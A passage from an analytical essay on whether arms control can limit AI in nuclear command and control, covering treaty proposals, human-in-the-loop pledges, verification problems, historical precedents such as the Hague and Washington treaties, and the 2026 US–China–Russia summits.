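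Under Albertson's plan, the United States and Russia would exchange data on their entire nuclear arsenals, notify each other of changes, and admit inspectors to sites including warhead stores. The treaty would have no numerical limits, or limits safely above New START's, so that Washington could respond to China's build-up. It would last five years, with an option for five more. The United States could withdraw if China's forces grew, and Russia could withdraw if American missile defences expanded. A second, shallower treaty would offer information sharing and limited access among all five recognised nuclear powers. Albertson says the plan has "no specific carveouts" for AI.

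He judges proposals by their purpose. Substantive ones address a near-term security problem and have the backing of defence officials, while others express an aspiration or score a point. He thinks Moscow and Beijing do not share American aspirations to reduce risk because they find risk useful, as Williams and Adamopoulos also concluded in 2022. He cites the five powers' January 2022 joint declaration on preventing nuclear war as one example of a statement that governments soon ignored. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The declaration is a discouraging precedent for Williams's proposal that three presidents pledge to keep a human in the loop.

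Williams can answer this in part, because her 2022 plan with Adamopoulos includes a formal successor to New START and puts informal steps first largely because a treaty is out of reach. Albertson's treaty would also need Senate approval, though he designed it to satisfy Congress by covering Russian weapons that New START missed. It would also require inspections, which Russia has been least willing to accept. Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits did not include them. Albertson accepts that Russia may refuse, in which case he would have Washington strengthen its own position and stop pursuing a deal, which is almost the reverse of Williams's approach.

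Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's success has depended little or not at all on whether it is legally binding, and that fear of retaliation in kind has mattered more. Even Albertson accepts that political statements can be substantive, citing the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, which Kühn and Williams also use as their model.

Albertson is right to value inspections, which still provide evidence that a declaration cannot. But they would work badly for AI because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, a state could update its software after the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build missiles. Leaving AI out is therefore sensible for a treaty of this kind. Such a treaty might even help a little with AI, since a warning system, automated or not, is less likely to misread a missile test that the other side has announced. But it leaves the main problem for others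 to solve, and Williams at least proposes something. She does not say how Washington would know that the informal steps had failed.

### What a human in the loop misses

Some critics accept the human-in-the-loop pledge but think it covers too little. In a 2026 update for War on the Rocks, Scharre and Michael Depp, who support the pledge, call China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control a valuable first step but say much work remains.

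In the Arms Control Today article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, explains what the pledge leaves out. He sees no evidence that any nuclear power intends to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures, but he considers it all but certain that AI will enter the systems around them. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other sensors and networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they believe about a crisis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) similarly sees less danger in removing people than in losing the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

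A hypothetical case, based on the mechanisms these writers describe, shows how this could happen. Two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one is prepared to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land.

1. A satellite photographs vehicles leaving an enemy base. An image-recognition model labels them nuclear missile launchers, but they carry conventional missiles.
2. Meanwhile, a cyberattack aimed at conventional forces disables a satellite that nuclear forces also use. A prediction tool combines the outage with the vehicle movements and rates a nuclear strike as likely. SIPRI thinks such tools may do well at predicting where a missile will land and badly at inferring what an enemy intends.
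3. An analyst has a language model summarise the situation. The summary reports launch preparations and omits the doubts. Nobody marks it as machine-written.
4. Officers in the nuclear command system, which contains no AI, receive both the prediction and the summary and take them for independent sources. They have minutes to assess them, and they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny.
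5. The president hears that several sources agree and orders a launch.

A person made the decision, so the state kept its pledge. People can make the same mistake without AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of AI's effects may differ little from those of earlier technology. But he worries that errors could spread through connected systems before anyone notices. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning of an American attack and did not pass it on. In the invented case, the summary removed the grounds for doubt before the warning reached anyone with Petrov's responsibility.

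The shortage of time, at least, is real, and a human in the loop is not much protection with only seconds to decide. Su and colleagues describe how India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan in May 2025. One strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

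Williams's other measures would help more than the pledge does. A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command might prevent the outage in step 2 if it covered satellites that also serve conventional forces. The rule on delegation could cover the assessment in step 4 if negotiators listed it. None of her proposals clearly covers the image model or the summary, which are part of ordinary intelligence work, although guidelines on responsible military use might cover them in general terms. The American commitment is broader than a pledge about launch alone, because it promises a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. But Su and colleagues find that governments have not said which actions those are.

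Williams does not ask for a ban on AI in sensors and intelligence because she thinks it can give leaders better information and more time. She and Jessica Cox published an article in 2021 on how AI could strengthen nuclear stability. Shanahan does not want a general ban either, but he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. SIPRI suggests training operators to challenge AI recommendations and to check information against several systems, which might have exposed the false agreement in step 4. These precautions are sensible, but they are mostly internal to a government, and a rival would struggle to confirm them.

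One idea from Su and colleagues, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, is better suited to an agreement between rivals. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A president could satisfy a human-in-the-loop pledge by ordering one to sea, even if software controlled the rest of its journey. Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a state could otherwise relabel a nuclear drone as a conventional one. That would close the loophole but make the ban much harder for militaries to accept.

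## The evidence on whether it could constrain military AI

Williams and her critics disagree about whether one state can tell if another is keeping an AI agreement, whether the nuclear powers would give anything up to reach one, and whether informal pledges last long enough to lead to firmer commitments. Some evidence on all three questions comes from history and from the meetings of Trump, Xi and Putin in the autumn of 2026.

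### Checking compliance

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe pointed out that almost all military technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it also has civilian uses, including many technologies that states have limited. Many other writers treat dual-use technology as nearly impossible to limit. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and argued that two properties affect whether arms control is feasible.

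One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. Heavy guns and armour make a battleship easy to tell from a freighter, but a satellite that can dock with another to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. The harder the two versions are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

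The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. This affects how much an inspection reveals. Inspecting a uranium enrichment plant reveals little beyond uranium enrichment, while inspecting a drone factory may reveal trade secrets and the weak points of many other drones. States therefore resist inspections of widely used technology even when they mean to comply.

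| Military and civilian versions | Use | Examples | What states achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Numerical limits, later with inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many limits, which states checked through their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons | Some limits, including intrusive nuclear inspections |
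| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost none |

The exception in the last group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification.

The cases that changed groups are better evidence than the table as a whole, which could simply reflect that rivals sign more agreements when they get along. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits.

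Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify and more widely used. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled in 1978–79, partly because the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The two governments still signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, so bad relations alone can't explain why the anti-satellite talks stalled.

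Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong with cyber weapons and drones, but this is an extrapolation, because AI is not among their 24 technologies. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they concede that states often had little to gain from limiting those anyway. They advise managing behaviour instead of capabilities, as do Kühn and Williams. The agreement is not entirely independent, since Vaynman and Volpe thank both of them for comments. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under such rules a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a dangerous naval manoeuvre, but not for a violation discovered only through a nuclear launch.

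To see the difference from classical arms control, suppose New START's cap of 1,550 warheads were still in force and an American team arrived at a missile base to check it.

1. Russia has already declared where its missiles are. When the team arrives, the Russians state how many warheads each missile at the base carries.
2. The team chooses one missile, which the Russians could not predict.
3. The Russians open its front end, with covers over the warheads to hide their design. The Americans count the covered objects and compare the total with the declaration.

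Suppose that Russia has 300 such missiles and has secretly put one extra warhead on 30 of them. New START allowed ten inspections of this kind a year. If the inspectors choose missiles at random, the chance that all ten inspections miss the cheating is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The team has a 65 percent chance of catching it within a year and an 88 percent chance within two. Even if the team fails, the extra warheads amount to only 2 percent of the cap. Cheating on a scale that mattered would be more likely to be caught.

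The same team would have nothing to count if it were checking a pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions. It could read Russian doctrine, watch an exercise, and see officers at their consoles, but software might still be able to send the order by another route. To rule that out, the team would need to examine every connected system, and Russia could change the code the next day. Checking only a sample of systems wouldn't help, because a single automated route is enough to break the pledge.

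Moscow would also be reckless to permit such an examination, which would show an enemy how to paralyse its nuclear command. Vaynman and Volpe's scheme does not fully account for this problem. AI in general has many uses, but AI in nuclear command has a narrow one, so by their reasoning it might belong with nuclear fuel plants, where states do accept inspectors. Inspection is unacceptable here because so much depends on the system.

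At least one such system stayed secret for years. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. The public learned of it only in 1993. Perimeter reportedly left the final decision to a crew in a bunker, so it might even have complied with a human-in-the-loop pledge.

Perry World House is more optimistic about writing rules for AI. It argues that armed forces absorb the technology slowly, so an agreement would not be obsolete within months, and that commercial testing standards are partly public, which makes them easier to cite than classified programmes. These points help more with drafting rules than with checking compliance. A more promising option might be to require a physical switch that only a person can close, since an inspector could at least look at it. Two governments could test this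 on a mock-up without exposing their real systems. If their engineers could not convince each other that no software bypassed the switch on the mock-up, the approach would be unlikely to work on real systems.

### What the powers would trade

In the CISSM abstract, Williams's hypothesis about new technologies has two conditions, economic benefit and freedom to keep developing and testing. The cases she named, the Hague Conventions and the Washington Naval Treaty, support the hypothesis unevenly.

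Russia called the Hague conference of 1899 partly because it could not easily afford to match Austria's new quick-firing artillery. The other governments rejected its proposal to freeze armies and military budgets, which would have saved money. Many of them accepted bans on expanding bullets, on shells designed to spread poison gas and, for five years, on dropping explosives from balloons, but these bans saved hardly anything. The time limit on the balloon ban, which the American delegation wanted, let governments reconsider once the technology improved. So the Hague agreements fit the second condition but contradict the first.

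They also show a drawback of the second condition, since limits that leave states free to develop a weapon may last only until the development succeeds. When governments renewed the balloon ban in 1907, Germany and France were among those that did not join, and both bombed from the air in the First World War. Germany's first large gas attack, at Ypres in 1915, released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, which arguably kept it within the wording of the gas ban.

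The Washington treaty of 1922 fits both conditions better. It stopped most battleship construction for ten years and saved its signatories a great deal of money. But battleships were an established technology, and the signatories were still learning to use the new one, the aircraft carrier. Although the treaty capped total carrier tonnage, it classed existing carriers as experimental, let navies replace them at any age, and did not limit the number of aircraft. Battleships were also easy to see, so Vaynman and Volpe's explanation accounts for the treaty about as well as Williams's does.

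With AI, the two conditions conflict. An agreement to build fewer data centres or train smaller models could save enormous sums, but it would restrict development. A human-in-the-loop pledge would neither save money nor restrict development. If both conditions were necessary, neither agreement should be possible, yet the United States and China accepted a version of the pledge in 2024. Governments may need an economic reward only when an agreement requires them to give something up. That would explain the pledge, but it offers little encouragement for more demanding agreements.

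Current policy gives no sign that Washington would make such sacrifices. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported Trump's rejection of such regulation on the day of the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

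States might accept limits on AI in return for concessions in another field, as Williams hoped when she proposed trades across domains. The Washington treaty is a good precedent. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. In return, those two agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific, which made it safer for Japan to have a smaller fleet. A negotiation over a single weapon could not have produced this trade of ships for bases.

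In recent years, linking arms control to other disputes has mostly stopped talks. The Arms Control Association reports that China chose not to follow up its November 2023 arms control meeting with the United States, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), Russia has made a change in American support for Ukraine a condition for further progress on nuclear risk.

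In fairness to integrated arms control, none of these was a trade between military capabilities. Each time, a government used the talks as leverage in a political dispute. But negotiators would probably struggle to invite one kind of linkage and exclude the other. If Washington proposes to discuss missiles, satellites and AI together because they all affect stability, Beijing can argue that weapons for Taiwan do too. Bessent took the opposite approach, insisting that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". If that understanding survives the chip restrictions, it will be some evidence for keeping AI separate.

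At Shenzhen, China seemed slightly more open to negotiating. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. Trump had told Fox News that morning that China, when asked to stop building, wanted to know whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons. If that account is accurate, Beijing has at least mentioned a condition, though it concerns nuclear weapons rather than AI, and Trump called meeting it "a hard thing". The next large American arms sale to Taiwan will be a better test of how dangerous linkage is. If China keeps attending talks on AI and nuclear risk afterwards, linkage is less dangerous than the record since 2023 suggests.

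### How long informal pledges last

Kühn and Williams take the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 as their model. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev answered within days with similar measures, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty.

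The initiatives were less successful at leading to further agreements. More than thirty years later, no treaty limits tactical nuclear weapons. The initiatives also provided for no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises. The circumstances were unusual too, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and both governments feared it would lose control of its weapons. Williams and Adamopoulos put informal steps before a treaty, but the 1991 initiatives came after one. The two governments had signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which provided for extensive inspections, two months before Bush's announcement.

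More recently, Trump turned down Putin's offer that both countries informally keep observing New START's limits, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Accepting the offer would not have required either side to change its weapons policy.

The commitments on AI are less specific than those of 1991, and several exist only in accounts of a conversation.

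| Date | Parties | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Almost 50 states by the end of the year, without China or Russia | US political declaration that governments endorse | General practices for responsible military AI |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Each government's account of a meeting between Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Each government's published list of results | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
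| November 2026 | United States, China and Russia | Joint written declaration | A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks |
| November 2026 | United States and China | Bessent's spoken account | Human involvement in military action that uses AI |

These steps do not build on one another very well. The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. The version that governments endorsed that November omitted this clause. The 2024 statement included human control again, but only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not define control or provide a way to verify it.

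The September 2026 agreement has the most practical detail. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue, a next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Judging by the passages in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet matches it closely, except that it has "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese version has "AI". Neither version refers to military or nuclear uses. In a separate paragraph, Xinhua reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum could matter more for nuclear risk than the AI dialogue, but the militaries had only promised to conclude it.

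The written and spoken results differed more at Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) is the full text of what the three presidents issued on 19 November. It has four points, one of which concerns refined petroleum, and contains nothing about AI. The fourth point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announces the dialogue on nuclear risks, but gives no date, list of participants or agenda for it.

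The understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. He gave two versions, one that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might allow it as long as a general had approved the campaign. No written statement from the talks contained either version. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), China's official account of the Trump–Xi meeting, published in Russian, reports that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's appeal, and it did not specifically concern military decisions. The report uses the language of agreement for a plan of action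 for the wider relationship, but not for this appeal.

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but the two governments will have no common text to consult if they later disagree about what their presidents promised. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative listed what a productive meeting might deliver, including a commitment by all three countries to meaningful human control over nuclear use, senior-level channels on AI and nuclear risk, and talks on a US–Chinese agreement to notify each other of missile tests. The declaration included none of these. The summit was a good opportunity to agree on human control, an easy version of Williams's proposal, because the United States and China had already accepted it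 in 2024 and only needed to repeat it with Putin. It may have been left out because Russia objected, or because nobody had prepared the wording for a meeting that lasted 80 minutes.

Kimball points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have run their P5 Process since 2010 without tangible results on arms control or disarmament. In the White House's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. That promise closely resembles a human-in-the-loop pledge, in that it concerns the settings of a weapon system, outsiders cannot check it, and a crew could reverse it in minutes. It may still be worth having, because a missile without a target is less likely to hit a city if someone launches it by accident. But governments have repeated the promise since the 1990s,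 and it has not led to limits on the missiles.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text there on human control of military AI would show that a spoken understanding can be put in writing. The text would be stronger evidence for Williams's approach if it also named the decisions that people must make.
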